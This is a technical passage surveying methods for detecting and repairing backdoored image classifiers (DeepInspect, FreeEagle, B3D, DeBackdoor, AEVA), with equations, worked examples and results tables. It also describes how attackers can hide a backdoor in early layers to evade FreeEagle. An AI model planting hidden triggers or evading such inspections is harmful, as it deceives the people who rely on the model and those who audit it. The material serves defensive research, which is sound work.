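Chen and colleagues pair the cutoff with a significance level of 0.05, but for normally distributed values a one-sided test at that level needs a cutoff of only 1.64. In their tests with a single target class, every infected model scored above 2 and every clean model scored below 2, but DeepInspect missed a model with seven target classes.

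### Whether DeepInspect is black-box

Chen and colleagues call DeepInspect a black-box method. They assume the inspector knows only the input size, the number of classes and the confidence scores for any query, and they suggest offering DeepInspect as a third-party service that needs only API access. According to *AEVA*, the method is not strictly black-box, because training the generator requires the model's parameters. *AEVA* credits Dong and colleagues with the same observation. In their slides, Dong and colleagues also list the need for gradients as a general limitation of defences that work on a finished model.

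The objection is right about the published algorithm. Confidence scores are enough to compute the value of all three losses. To train the generator, though, the inspector must know how the loss changes with each generator weight w. Writing x′ for the stamped image x + G(z, t), the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂D · ∂D/∂x′ · ∂G/∂w

The first factor depends only on the model's output, and the last depends only on the generator, which belongs to the inspector. The middle factor is the rate at which the inspected model's output changes with each pixel, and computing it exactly takes a backward pass through the model, even if the model's weights are frozen. The gradients of L_trigger and L_GAN contain this factor, but the gradient of L_pert does not, because L_pert depends only on the generator's output. The model inversion that comes before generator training also uses gradient descent on the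 inspected model.

An inspector with probability access could estimate the middle factor by querying noisy copies of each stamped image, as B3D-SS does for its substitute images. The inspector would then pass the estimated slope for each pixel back through the generator, where the gradients are exact. With 32 images per step and 50 noisy copies of each, one training step takes 1,600 queries, and 5,000 steps take 8 million. If a decoder sits in front of the model, adding the noise to the short code instead of the pixels should give better estimates, because the code has far fewer values. Chen and colleagues report no run of this kind, so its results may not match theirs.

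### Repairing the model without clean data

The trained generator can also help to remove the backdoor. After identifying a target class t, Chen and colleagues generate a series of triggers for it and add them to 15% of the inverted images, keeping the labels those images had before. They retrain the model for 10 epochs (passes through the data) on these images together with the rest of the inverted set, and use another 10% of the set to choose settings such as the learning rate. The model learns that the trigger should not change its answer. Chen and colleagues tested the repair on five models, with these results in percent:

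| Model | Classes | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 100.0 | 7.4 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| GTSRB road signs | 43 | 98.9 | 8.8 | 96.1 | 97.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 98.3 | 9.4 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 99.9 | 9.7 | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 97.4 | 8.9 | 71.4 | 70.9 |

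The accuracy figures for ResNet-18 count an answer as correct if the true class is among the model's five best guesses.

The drop is large and accuracy hardly changes, but the remaining success rate of 9.7% is high for a face model with 2,622 classes, where a random guess would hit the target class about once in 2,600 tries. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten photographs would get at least one through about 64% of the time. Chen and colleagues say the repair can lower the rate to about 3% with clean data.

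The repair worked much better than Neural Cleanse did with inverted images in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Chen, Zeng and colleagues, where a similar square trigger still succeeded 99.1% of the time. The generator's variety of triggers may explain some of the difference, but the models and datasets also differed.

Chen and colleagues also report that the repaired models pass DeepInspect's own test, with deviation factors between 1.42 and 1.82. This is weak evidence that the models are clean, because retraining taught them to resist that generator's triggers. A search with another method, such as Neural Cleanse on generator images, would be a better check.

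### The follow-up drops the generator

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), from the same group at the University of California, San Diego, note in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* that DeepInspect's running time grows significantly for large models. Their method uses no generator or gradients. It adds ready-made patches to example images and observes the model's output.

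The search works because it assumes a narrow family of triggers, single-colour polygons placed somewhere on the object in the picture. In experiments on backdoored models with known triggers, the exact shape and rotation had little effect, so a square can stand in for any polygon. Size was critical. Colour also mattered, but many colours besides the attacker's worked.

The search picks a random colour, makes squares of nine sizes and places them at a fixed point on images of each class. It counts how often the model confidently changes its answer. A threshold of three working sizes best separated backdoored models from clean ones. One random colour exposed a backdoored model 54% of the time. If colours succeed independently, four would raise that to about 96%. Detection accuracy was highest with four colours and fell with more, because each extra colour adds another chance of a false alarm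 on a clean model.

If a model passes, the method then tests it for photo-filter triggers, which change the colours of the whole picture. This test applies each of five known Instagram filters to the example images, so it can't find a filter that isn't on the list. The square search is likewise likely to miss a patch with a detailed pattern.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models from the third TrojAI round. It reached an AUC of 0.90 on 288 models that they had not used for tuning. ABS, a detector that needs full access to the model because it stimulates individual neurons, reached 0.91 on the same models.

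The follow-up needs only the model's output scores, so it is black-box in a way that DeepInspect is not. However, it also takes clean example images, and the TrojAI models came with 10 or 20 per class. It therefore belongs with DeBackdoor among the methods that use a few clean images and output probabilities, and it doesn't help an inspector who has gradients but no clean data.

### Exciting neurons from random noise

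The data-free detector that Wang and colleagues describe in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, which comes from a different group than Neural Cleanse, starts from a random image such as pure noise. It puts a mask m and a pattern on the image by the same formula as Neural Cleanse and then solves

maximise over m, the pattern and w:  Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ(x′) − λ · |m|

Here x′ is the stamped image and rᵢ is the activation of neuron i just before the model's final classifying layers. The weights wᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the search adjusts them along with the trigger. If three neurons have activations of 2, 3 and 10, equal weights give a weighted sum of 5, while putting all the weight on the third neuron gives 10. The search therefore tends to concentrate the weight on whichever neuron responds most strongly, and in a backdoored model this is often a neuron that responds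 to the trigger.

This objective doesn't include a target class, so the inspector runs one search per starting image, however many classes the model has, and finds the target class afterwards. For each class, the inspector averages the increase in the model's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) from the starting image to the stamped one. A class is suspect if its average is above a threshold.

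In one example with ten images, the logit of the target class rose by at least 600 in the backdoored model, while no logit in a clean model rose by more than 10. In the experiments, any threshold between 55 and 400 detected more than 85% of the backdoored models and correctly classified more than 90% of the clean ones. When it started from noise, the detector had an AUC of 0.99, though on only 10 backdoored and 10 clean models.

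Weaker backdoors were harder to find. When Wang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images, the trigger worked 82% of the time and the AUC was 0.94. At 0.5%, the trigger worked 30% of the time and the AUC fell to 0.70.

### Inspecting only the later layers

*FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the noise-based detector on many more models and got much worse results. The paper's own detector, also called FreeEagle, cuts the model in two at an intermediate layer instead of creating images. The early layers extract features, such as edges and shapes, and the later layers turn these features into a class. In a backdoored model, the later layers must let the trigger's features override those of the true class. Fu and colleagues argue that this leaves a slight bias towards the target class even when no trigger is present. For example, the model might give the target class a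 probability of 0.01 where other wrong classes get 0.00001.

To measure this bias, FreeEagle makes an artificial set of features for each class c. It starts from random values and uses gradient descent to minimize

ℓ(c, f₂(h)) + 0.005 · ‖h‖₂

where h is the set of features, f₂ is the later part of the model and ‖h‖₂ is the overall size of h. If the layer before the cut can output only positive numbers or zero, FreeEagle imposes the same limit on h. It repeats the optimization from a second random start and averages the two results.

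Feeding each class's features through the later layers gives a table with one row per class and one column per possible answer. FreeEagle ignores the cells where the two classes are the same and averages each column. A column with an unusually high average points to a target class. The score for the model is

(largest average − Q₃) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of the column averages. If the quartiles are 0.0002 and 0.0004 and the largest average is 0.0030, the score is 0.0026 / 0.0002 = 13.

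Naturally similar classes complicate this. A clean CIFAR-10 model has a high average for cats because dog features look a little like cat features. When a backdoor gives another class a similarly high average, the largest average no longer stands out, and the score can fall below that of a clean model. Fu and colleagues therefore measure how far the score is from a typical clean value, which they set at 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones.

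FreeEagle was compared with five other detectors on thousands of models. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that three of the detectors caught at false-alarm rates of at most 5%. All the triggers are small patches. Some work on images of any class and others only on images of one source class.

| Models | Trigger works on | FreeEagle | Noise-based detector | Neural Cleanse with training data |
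|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | Any class | 99 | 23 | 100 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 | Any class | 99 | 76 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Any class | 98 | 0 | 90 |
| MNIST, small network | Any class | 97 | 5 | 83 |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | One class | 89 | 19 | 21 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 | One class | 74 | 18 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | One class | 71 | 0 | 7 |
| MNIST, small network | One class | 78 | 4 | 23 |

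The noise-based detector's poor results conflict with the AUC of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues reported. Fu and colleagues suggest that the detector works better on deep networks, which fits its better score on the 50-layer ResNet. They also ran this competing method with default settings, which may understate what it can do. The detector is still a poor choice for small networks unless the inspector first tries it on a model with a known backdoor.

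The results for all the models together are more realistic because an inspector doesn't know the type of attack in advance. With one threshold for every dataset, architecture and trigger type, FreeEagle detected 65% of the backdoored models, compared with 28% for Neural Cleanse and 11% for the noise-based detector. Fu and colleagues did not test DeepInspect, so there is no direct comparison between it and FreeEagle.

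FreeEagle needs no images from the inspector, but its threshold must be calibrated on other models. Fu and colleagues set it using 30% of their own clean and backdoored models. An inspector with only one model would have to train reference models on a public dataset, and the threshold may not carry over to a different task. The method also works less well on models with few classes, where outliers are hard to identify, and on backdoored models trained without data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes).

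Attackers who know about FreeEagle can try to hide the backdoor in the early layers by training these layers to give triggered images the same features as real images of the target class. When the attacker and the inspector both cut a road-sign model at layer 10, FreeEagle caught only 44% of the backdoored models, but the trigger then worked only about 5% of the time. When the attacker cut at layer 16 and the inspector at layer 10, FreeEagle caught 79%. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend an early cut, around the middle of a small network and around layer 10 of one with more than 30 layers.

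Unlike DeepInspect, FreeEagle doesn't produce a trigger, so an inspector can't check its result by stamping a patch on new images. But its table gives a good starting point for finding a trigger. The column with the high average suggests the target class, and the largest entry in that column suggests a source class. The inspector can make substitute images of that source class alone and search for a patch that sends them to the suspected target. This could also recover a trigger that works on only one class, which a search over images of every class would probably miss.

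## Searching when the model returns probabilities

Without gradients, an inspector with probability access must use queries alone to find which changes to a trigger lower the loss. B3D estimates the best direction of change from the losses of many random triggers. DeBackdoor instead tries one small change at a time and keeps mostly those that lower the loss.

Both methods need the probability of the candidate class c for every query, and Dong and colleagues assume that the model returns probabilities for all its classes. Some services list only the five most likely classes. Early in a search, c is often not among them, so the inspector cannot compute the loss.

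### A random trigger with adjustable odds

B3D keeps the Neural Cleanse objective, written here as F(m, p; c): the cross-entropy loss for class c on the stamped images plus λ times the mask size. It treats the mask as a real sticker would, with every pixel either covered (1) or not (0). A mask like that can't change gradually, so B3D gives each pixel a probability of being covered, draws random masks with those probabilities, and adjusts the probabilities until the loss is low on average:

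minimise over θm and θp:  J = E[ F(m, p; c) ]

m ~ Bernoulli(g(θm)),  p = g(p′),  p′ ~ Normal(θp, σ²),  g(x) = ½ · (tanh(x) + 1)

A Bernoulli variable is 1 with a set probability and 0 otherwise. The function g turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For example, g(0) is 0.5 and g(1.5) is 0.95. Each mask pixel has its own θm and each colour value has its own θp. The search can move both to any value because g keeps the resulting probabilities and brightnesses in range.

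Each mask either covers a pixel or doesn't, but the average loss changes smoothly with the probability of covering it. Suppose the loss is 0.4 when a certain pixel is covered and 2.3 when it isn't. If the pixel is covered with probability g, the average loss is 0.4g + 2.3(1 − g), which falls in a straight line by 1.9 as g goes from 0 to 1. The search can therefore lower the average loss by gradually increasing g.

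### The estimator for the mask

The average loss J is the sum, over all possible masks, of each mask's probability π(m) times its loss F(m). Only π depends on θm. Since the derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π, the slope of J is itself an average over random masks:

∂J/∂θm = E[ F(m) · ∂ log π(m) / ∂θm ]

The inspector can therefore estimate it by drawing masks and querying the model. B3D flips each pixel's coin independently, so log π(m) is a sum with one term per pixel, and the slope for a pixel involves only its own term:

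log π = m · log g + (1 − m) · log(1 − g)

The derivative of this term with respect to g is m/g − (1 − m)/(1 − g), which simplifies to (m − g) / (g(1 − g)). The derivative of g with respect to θm is 2g(1 − g). Multiplying the two cancels g(1 − g) and leaves 2(m − g). With k random masks m₁ to mₖ, the estimate is

∂J/∂θm ≈ (1/k) · Σⱼ F(mⱼ, g(θp); c) · 2(mⱼ − g(θm))

For the pixel above, θm = 0 gives g = 0.5. A mask that covers the pixel contributes 0.4 × 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, and a mask that doesn't contributes 2.3 × 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −2.3. The two masks are equally likely, so the slope is the average of their contributions, (0.4 − 2.3) / 2 = −0.95. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so θm rises and the pixel becomes more likely to be covered. Adam's first step is about as large as its learning rate, 0.05, regardless of the size of the slope. That step raises the probability only from 0.5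 to 0.525, and reaching 0.95 takes about thirty steps of 0.05 in θm.

In a real search, each random mask differs from the last in hundreds of pixels, and its loss reflects their combined effect. Averaging over masks separates the effects of individual pixels, but imperfectly. Suppose a pixel has no effect and the loss is 2.0 for every mask. If 28 of 50 masks happen to cover it, the estimate is (28 × 2.0 − 22 × 2.0) / 50 = 0.24, although the true slope is zero. A common remedy is to subtract the batch's average loss from each loss before multiplying. This removes the error in the example and barely changes the estimate's average value. Dong and colleagues' published algorithm does not include this step, but it requires no extra queries.

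The idea of adjusting a distribution instead of a single candidate comes from Natural Evolution Strategies, a family of gradient-free optimizers. The standard version also rescales the slope, which for a mask pixel means dividing by 4g(1 − g). Dong and colleagues omit this step because g approaches 0 or 1 as the search settles, and at g = 0.999 the division would multiply any sampling error by 250.

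### The pattern and the full loop

For the pattern, B3D adds random noise ε to θp and weights each noise array by the loss it produces:

∂J/∂θp ≈ (1/(kσ)) · Σⱼ F(g(θm), g(θp + σεⱼ); c) · εⱼ

B3D-SS uses the same kind of estimate to make its synthetic images. Here B3D scales the noise by σ = 0.1 before g turns the result into brightness values.

B3D holds the mask fixed at the probabilities g(θm), which act as a soft mask, while it estimates the slope for the pattern. It then holds the pattern at g(θp) while it estimates the slope for the mask. Fixing the other array at one typical value is an approximation, since exact slopes would require averaging over that array too, but it avoids a second layer of random draws.

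In each iteration for class c, B3D draws a random minibatch of clean images. It samples 50 masks and computes the loss of each on the minibatch, then does the same with 50 noisy patterns. It uses these losses to estimate the gradients for the mask and the pattern, which it passes to Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. Each iteration takes 100 queries per image in the minibatch. Like Neural Cleanse, B3D adjusts λ during the search and runs a separate search for each class.

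The number of random draws, k, matters most among the new settings. Too few draws make the estimates so noisy that the search becomes unstable, and too many waste queries. Dong and colleagues found that any value from 20 to 100 gave similar results.

The search ends with probabilities, which the inspector must turn into a trigger. Covering every pixel whose probability is at least 0.5 gives a sticker with hard edges. Dong and colleagues, however, compare mask sizes between classes by adding up the unrounded probabilities. A pixel with probability 0.3 adds 0.3 to the size but is left out of the rounded sticker, so it is worth measuring the attack success rate again after rounding.

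### Hard-edged masks and faint ones

Neural Cleanse allows mask values between 0 and 1, so a faint tint with a value of 0.1 over 200 pixels has a mask size of 20, the same as a solid sticker of 20 pixels. The tint behaves like an adversarial perturbation, which can fool a clean model, so Neural Cleanse sometimes finds a small mask for a class with no backdoor.

Dong and colleagues show this happening on a clean CIFAR-10 model. The Neural Cleanse masks for nine of the classes measured between 30 and 45, but the mask for class 1 measured only 20.48 because it was faint, though it covered a large region. B3D's smallest mask on the same model measured 31.59. B3D's random masks count each covered pixel in full, so spreading a trigger thinly over the picture doesn't make its mask smaller.

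B3D raised fewer false alarms than Neural Cleanse on clean ResNet-18 models, flagging two of 50 compared with eight. On clean VGG-16 models, each method flagged one of 50, so the benefit seems to depend on the architecture. B3D's masks for planted triggers were somewhat larger. For 3 × 3 triggers on CIFAR-10, they averaged 3.5 in size, compared with 2.3 for Neural Cleanse, but they were still far smaller than the masks for clean classes.

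### When a mask counts as too small

Dong and colleagues found that the anomaly index worked poorly in some cases, especially for models with few classes, because it relies on mask sizes following a normal distribution. They added a second rule, which flags any class whose mask is smaller than a quarter of the median size, and also applied it to Neural Cleanse for a fair comparison.

The quarter rule is needed, for example, when a model has only two classes, such as one that labels scans healthy or diseased. The median is then halfway between the two mask sizes, so both are the same distance from it and the anomaly index is always 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67. The index therefore can't flag the model, however small one mask is. The quarter rule flags it if one mask is more than seven times as large as the other.

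Dong and colleagues do not state how the two rules combine, but the clean CIFAR-10 model in their appendix makes it fairly clear that either rule is enough by itself. The median of the ten Neural Cleanse sizes is 35.6 and the scaled deviation is 3.53, so class 1, with a size of 20.48, has an index of (35.6 − 20.48) / 3.53 = 4.3. A quarter of the median is 8.9, so the quarter rule does not flag class 1, but Neural Cleanse still counted the model as backdoored.

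In the same appendix, B3D's ten masks for this clean model have a median of 42.2 and a scaled deviation of 4.93, which gives the smallest mask an index of 2.15. With the usual cutoff of 2, B3D would also have flagged the model, yet the appendix presents the mistake as one that only Neural Cleanse made. Dong and colleagues give no cutoff and may have used a higher one. Because a B3D index just above 2 is weak evidence of a backdoor, an inspector who implements B3D should set the cutoff using a clean model of a similar kind.

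### Screening inputs to a model that stays in use

A customer who finds a backdoor in a model behind an API cannot retrain it, and may have to keep using it for a while. Dong and colleagues suggest a filter built from the recovered trigger. For each incoming image x, the customer queries the model twice, once with x and once with the recovered trigger stamped on it, and compares the two answers:

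S(x) = KL( f(x) ‖ f(A(x, m, p)) )

Here A(x, m, p) is the stamped image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. S is large for a clean image because stamping it changes the model's prediction to the target class. If an image already carries the attacker's trigger, the model already predicts the target class, so stamping changes little and S is small. The customer rejects any image whose S is below a threshold.

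Suppose a model has three classes and the attacker's target is the first. A clean image gets probabilities of 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03, and the stamped copy gets 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. S is then about 4.3. An image that already has the attacker's trigger might get 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 before stamping and the same 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 afterwards. S is then about 0.004.

Dong and colleagues tested the filter with triggers from four searches, including TABOR, a gradient method that adds more penalty terms to the Neural Cleanse objective. They compared it with two filters that don't need a recovered trigger. STRIP perturbs each input and flags it if the predictions stay unusually stable, and kernel density estimation scores how typical an input is. The table gives the AUC for telling triggered images from clean ones, averaged over the backdoored models.

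| Filter | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.933 | 0.494 | 0.713 |
| Kernel density | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.933 |
| Trigger from Neural Cleanse | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.981 |
| Trigger from TABOR | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.984 |
| Trigger from B3D | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.981 |
| Trigger from B3D-SS | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.983 |

The choice of search made almost no difference to how well the filter worked. Even the triggers that B3D-SS recovered without clean data did nearly as well as the others, so the filter works with a trigger that activates the backdoor, and the trigger doesn't have to be an exact copy of the attacker's patch.

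The filter is likely to reject clean images that truly belong to the target class, because the model assigns them to that class both before and after stamping, which makes S small. If the filter could not separate these images from triggered ones at all, the AUC on CIFAR-10 could not exceed about 0.95, because one test image in ten belongs to the target class. The measured AUC is 0.996, so either S still differs between the two kinds of image or the test left out images of the target class. Dong and colleagues do not say which. A customer should measure how many genuine target-class images the filter rejects before relying on it, especially if the target class is an important one, such as "stop".

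The filter should also catch other triggers for the same target class. In a model with two triggers for one class, B3D recovered only one. An image with the other trigger gets the target class both before and after stamping, so its S is small as well. If a model has backdoors for two different classes, the customer has to run the comparison with a recovered trigger for each class.

### DeBackdoor's smoothed success rate

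DeBackdoor (Popovic et al.) searches for a trigger with a high attack success rate, because attackers generally want one that works on at least 95% of images. It judges each class by the best rate it finds instead of comparing mask sizes. The inspector limits the trigger's size in advance, so the objective needs no size penalty.

To register improvements that leave every predicted class unchanged, DeBackdoor replaces each image's yes-or-no result with a value between 0 and 1:

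smoothed rate = (1/b) · Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ(x)))

The sum runs over b clean images. For each stamped image, δ(x) is the score of the target class minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is positive when the attack succeeds. λ controls how sharp the transition from failure to success is, and is unrelated to the λ in Neural Cleanse's size penalty. With a very large λ the formula gives the ordinary attack success rate, and with λ = 0 it gives 0.5 for every trigger. Popovic and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.6, and in their experiments the smoothed rate correlated with the ordinary one at 0.9998.

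The paper describes the scores in δ as output probabilities, but its published numbers do not fit this description. The difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so with λ = 0.6 the smoothed rate would always be between 35% and 65%. But the paper reports average rates from 10.2% to 99.9% and uses a cutoff of 95%. Its code most likely uses the model's raw scores, which have a much wider range.

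An inspector who sees only probabilities can still recover the score differences the search needs. The difference between two raw scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, because the conversion to probabilities exponentiates the scores and divides them by the same total. Suppose a patch raises the probability of class c from 0.10 to 0.30, while the leading class falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The log ratio rises from ln(0.10/0.60) = −1.79 to ln(0.30/0.50) = −0.51, and the image's contribution to the smoothed rate rises from 0.25 to 0.42, although the predicted class has not changed.

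In the experiments, 32 clean images were enough for DeBackdoor. Larger batches estimate the true success rate more accurately but take longer. The smallest clean set that Dong and colleagues used with B3D had 500 images, for the ImageNet subset.

### Annealing over trigger templates

DeBackdoor searches by simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger, and at each step it makes a slightly changed copy and computes the smoothed rate of both. If the copy has a higher rate, DeBackdoor keeps it. If the copy has a lower rate, DeBackdoor keeps it with a probability that is close to 1 at the start and falls to 0 by the end. Hill climbing, which accepts only improvements, stops as soon as no small change helps, even if a much better trigger exists.

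The acceptance probability depends on a temperature T, which at step k of s steps is

T = ε · ( 1/(k + ε) − 1/(s + ε) )

where ε sets how quickly the temperature drops. With s = 10,000, the number of steps that Popovic and colleagues used for patches, and an ε of 100, T is 0.98 at the first step, 0.49 at step 100, 0.08 at step 1,000 and exactly 0 at the last step. In the standard form of annealing, the probability of accepting a drop of size d is e^(−d/T). A change that lowers the smoothed rate by 0.02 would then be accepted 96% of the time at step 100, 78% of the time at step 1,000 and almost never at step 9,000.

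The inspector also has to give DeBackdoor templates for the kinds of trigger to consider. The patch template consists of a location, a size, a shape and a pattern, and a small change to it means altering one pixel, moving the patch or changing its outline. For blended triggers, which lay a pattern faintly over the whole picture, DeBackdoor searches over the pattern and its strength at each pixel.

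Templates can also describe triggers that a mask and pattern cannot. The WaNet attack, for example, bends each picture slightly by shifting a small grid of control points sideways and up or down. The resulting change differs from picture to picture, but the grid stays the same, so DeBackdoor can search for the grid itself. The grid has between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 points, which amounts to only 18 to 72 numbers, and the search took 1,000 steps instead of 10,000.

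Some backdoors send each class to a different target, or work on images of only one class. DeBackdoor looks for these by running the same search on clean images from one source class at a time and reporting the source-target pair with the highest rate. A ten-class model then needs 90 searches for each template instead of 10, and the inspector needs enough clean images of every class.

### The 95% cutoff

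DeBackdoor flags a model if the best trigger for any class has a smoothed rate above 95%. The rule applies to each class separately, so it works as well with two classes as with a thousand, and it still works if the attacker has planted triggers for most of the classes. An outlier test is less reliable in that case because small masks would no longer be unusual.

The rule depends on the size limit that the inspector sets, because a large enough patch can make any model choose any class. Popovic and colleagues saw this on MNIST, where some planted triggers measured 10 × 10 pixels, about 13% of the picture. When the search could use patches that large, it reached rates near 100% on clean models too, mostly by placing the patch in the centre and in effect drawing a new digit over the old one. The digit 8 was the easiest target, since other digits need little change to look like it.

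It therefore helps to run the patch search with several size limits, starting with a small one. A class that passes 95% with a 3 × 3 pixel patch is much more suspicious than one that needs 10 × 10. If the inspector can find a clean model for a similar task, running the same searches on it shows the patch size at which the rule stops being informative.

Templates that only approximate the attacker's trigger cause the opposite problem, because backdoored models can score below the cutoff. DeBackdoor has no exact template for LIRA, an attack that trains a second network to produce faint noise for each picture, so it searches for one fixed noise pattern instead. On CIFAR-10 models with a LIRA backdoor, the average rate was only 75.0%, well below the cutoff but still far above the 15.8% average for clean models. Popovic and colleagues recommend a lower cutoff when the template is approximate.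 This is sensible, but the inspector must know what clean models score with that template.

With only 32 images, the ordinary success rate is also coarse. Each image changes it by about three percentage points, so a trigger can still pass if it fails on one image, but not if it fails on two. A trigger with a true success rate of 90% would pass on 32 fresh images about one time in six. It is more likely to pass on the images used in the search, which is another reason to hold some images back and measure the ordinary rate on those.

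A high score also does not prove bad intent. Some vendors plant triggers as watermarks to prove later that a model is theirs, and DeBackdoor cannot distinguish a watermark from an attack. The inspector can ask the vendor, but a watermark that forces a chosen class is as dangerous as a backdoor if anyone else learns it.

### When to estimate slopes and when to search directly

B3D has difficulty moving a trigger. To shift a 4 × 4 square one pixel to the right, it has to cover four pixels and uncover four others, and the trigger may work less well at every stage in between. DeBackdoor can make this shift in a single change. B3D also has difficulty with colours. If a pixel's probability of being covered has fallen to 0.01, changing its colour has almost no effect on the stamped image, so the slope of the objective with respect to that colour is close to zero. The colour then stays wrong, and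 covering the pixel with the wrong colour doesn't improve the objective. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, 2022) traces the poor local solutions of Neural Cleanse to this multiplication of mask and pattern. B3D's objective contains the same product, and its random draws probably reduce the problem but don't remove it.

Direct search also works better when an API rounds its probabilities. If two triggers get the same rounded probabilities, annealing accepts the new one and keeps trying changes until one alters those probabilities. B3D's weighted sums contain only noise in that situation.

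Estimating slopes is better suited to triggers with many values. Each B3D iteration adjusts every pixel and colour at once, whereas DeBackdoor's patch template may change a single pixel per step. A patch of 24 × 24 pixels has 1,728 colour values, so 10,000 steps would allow about six attempts at each, even if none were used to move or reshape the patch. B3D also needs no size limit or template in advance. Its mask can be two separate spots or an irregular outline, whereas DeBackdoor's patch template describes one continuous patch.

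Popovic and colleagues make a stronger case for annealing. They ran DeBackdoor and B3D on models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition, and DeBackdoor performed better. They explain this partly by their smoothed objective and partly by citing proofs that annealing finds the best solution if it runs long enough. The first explanation does not really apply, because B3D's cross-entropy loss is already smooth. The proofs are weak support too, since they generally require the temperature to fall far more slowly than it does in DeBackdoor. A 5 × 5 colour patch whose values can only be 0 or 1 has 2⁷⁵ possible patterns in each of 784 positions on a CIFAR-10 image, and 10,000 steps can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

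The search can succeed anyway because a backdoored model usually responds to many triggers besides the planted one. Dong and colleagues tried one-pixel triggers at every position in the image on five CIFAR-10 models, and the triggers worked at many positions the attacker had never used. Popovic and colleagues compared the patterns of recovered and planted patches by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.02, barely better than for random patterns, yet the recovered patches usually had higher success rates than the planted ones. A backdoor that responded only to its exact trigger would be much harder for either search to find.

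DeBackdoor is the better starting point when the model has few classes or the inspector has only a few dozen clean images. B3D makes more sense when the inspector has hundreds of images or more and no good guess about the trigger's shape or size, and the model has at least ten or so classes. Whichever method is used, testing the trigger it finds on a separate set of images takes little effort. If the other method then identifies the same target class, the inspector has two fairly independent reasons to suspect that class.

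## Searching when the model returns only a label

B3D and DeBackdoor follow small changes in probability, which aren't visible when a camera unit outputs only a label such as "stop sign". AEVA doesn't need these probabilities because it studies how single images cross into a class instead of looking for a patch. REStore looks for a trigger using a simulation technique designed for rare events.

### Why the patch search stalls

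Suppose an inspector runs B3D on the camera unit and replaces the loss with the share of images that the unit does not assign to candidate class c. Early in the search, none of the 50 random masks is likely to get any image assigned to c, so all 50 have a loss of 1 and the losses give no information about which pixels help. DeBackdoor would also stall if its objective were the ordinary attack success rate. Every small change to a patch would score 0%, and the search would move at random until a patch happened to get an image assigned to c.

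A label gives information about slope only near a decision boundary, which is the set of images where the model's answer changes from one class to another. If an image lies at the edge of class c, a slight change can move it into or out of the class, and the label shows which. Label-only attacks on ordinary models use this to find small changes that fool the model. A trigger search would need every stamped image to be near the boundary of c, and *AEVA* points out that this is hard to achieve with labels alone.

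The search is still difficult when an inspector starts from a patch that already works, such as a photograph of class c that covers the whole picture, and shrinks it step by step. All the images share one patch, but each image has its own boundary. A patch that leaves one stop sign right at the edge of class c may leave another far inside it and a third far outside, so at any step the model's labels are useful for only a few images.

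Guo, Li and Liu, who developed AEVA, therefore give up the shared patch and look for a separate change to each image.

### From a patch to an added change

Stamping a trigger replaces the pixels under the mask, but it can also be written as an addition. With mask m, pattern p and μ = m · p,

(1 − m) · x + m · p = x + μ − m · x

The right-hand side adds μ to the picture and then subtracts the original pixels under the mask. Guo and colleagues drop the last term and bound the error this causes. Their first lemma concerns any smooth function whose slope with respect to each pixel is at most C. Changing a picture changes the value of the function by at most C times the sum of the pixel changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the dropped term changes each covered pixel by at most 1, so the average loss F of the stamped images satisfies

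F ≤ average of ℓ(c, f(x + μ)) + C · ‖μ‖₀

Here ‖μ‖₀ is the number of non-zero values in μ, which stands in for the number of covered pixels. No efficient method is known for minimising such a count, so Guo and colleagues replace it with ‖μ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values. This is a standard substitute that also favours solutions with few non-zero values. The new objective is

minimise over μ:  Σ ℓ(c, f(x + μ)) + λ · ‖μ‖₁

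The mask has disappeared, and what remains is an ordinary adversarial attack with a penalty on the size of the change.

The bound is a reason to try this objective, but it guarantees little. If C is 2 and the trigger covers 16 pixels, the two losses could differ by 32, although a model that gives class c a probability of one in a million has a loss of only 13.8. The count also misses black trigger pixels, because m · p is zero there even though the mask covers them. Replacing ‖μ‖₀ with ‖μ‖₁ breaks the bound as well, since the sum is smaller than the count when the values are below 1. Finally, the bound applies to one μ shared by all images, while AEVA solves for a new μ for each image. The case for AEVA therefore depends on what these perturbations look like in practice.

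### Where the change should end up

Guo and colleagues expect the perturbation for the attacker's target class to concentrate on the pixels the trigger covers. They support this with two lemmas, each proved for a model much simpler than a neural network.

The first of these is about a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The slope with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight times a number common to all pixels. A perturbation that starts at zero and follows the slope is therefore a scaled copy of the weights. The lemma is that the share of the perturbation outside the trigger falls to zero as the number of poisoned training images grows without limit. The proof uses a squared-error loss and leaves out the penalty on ‖μ‖₁.

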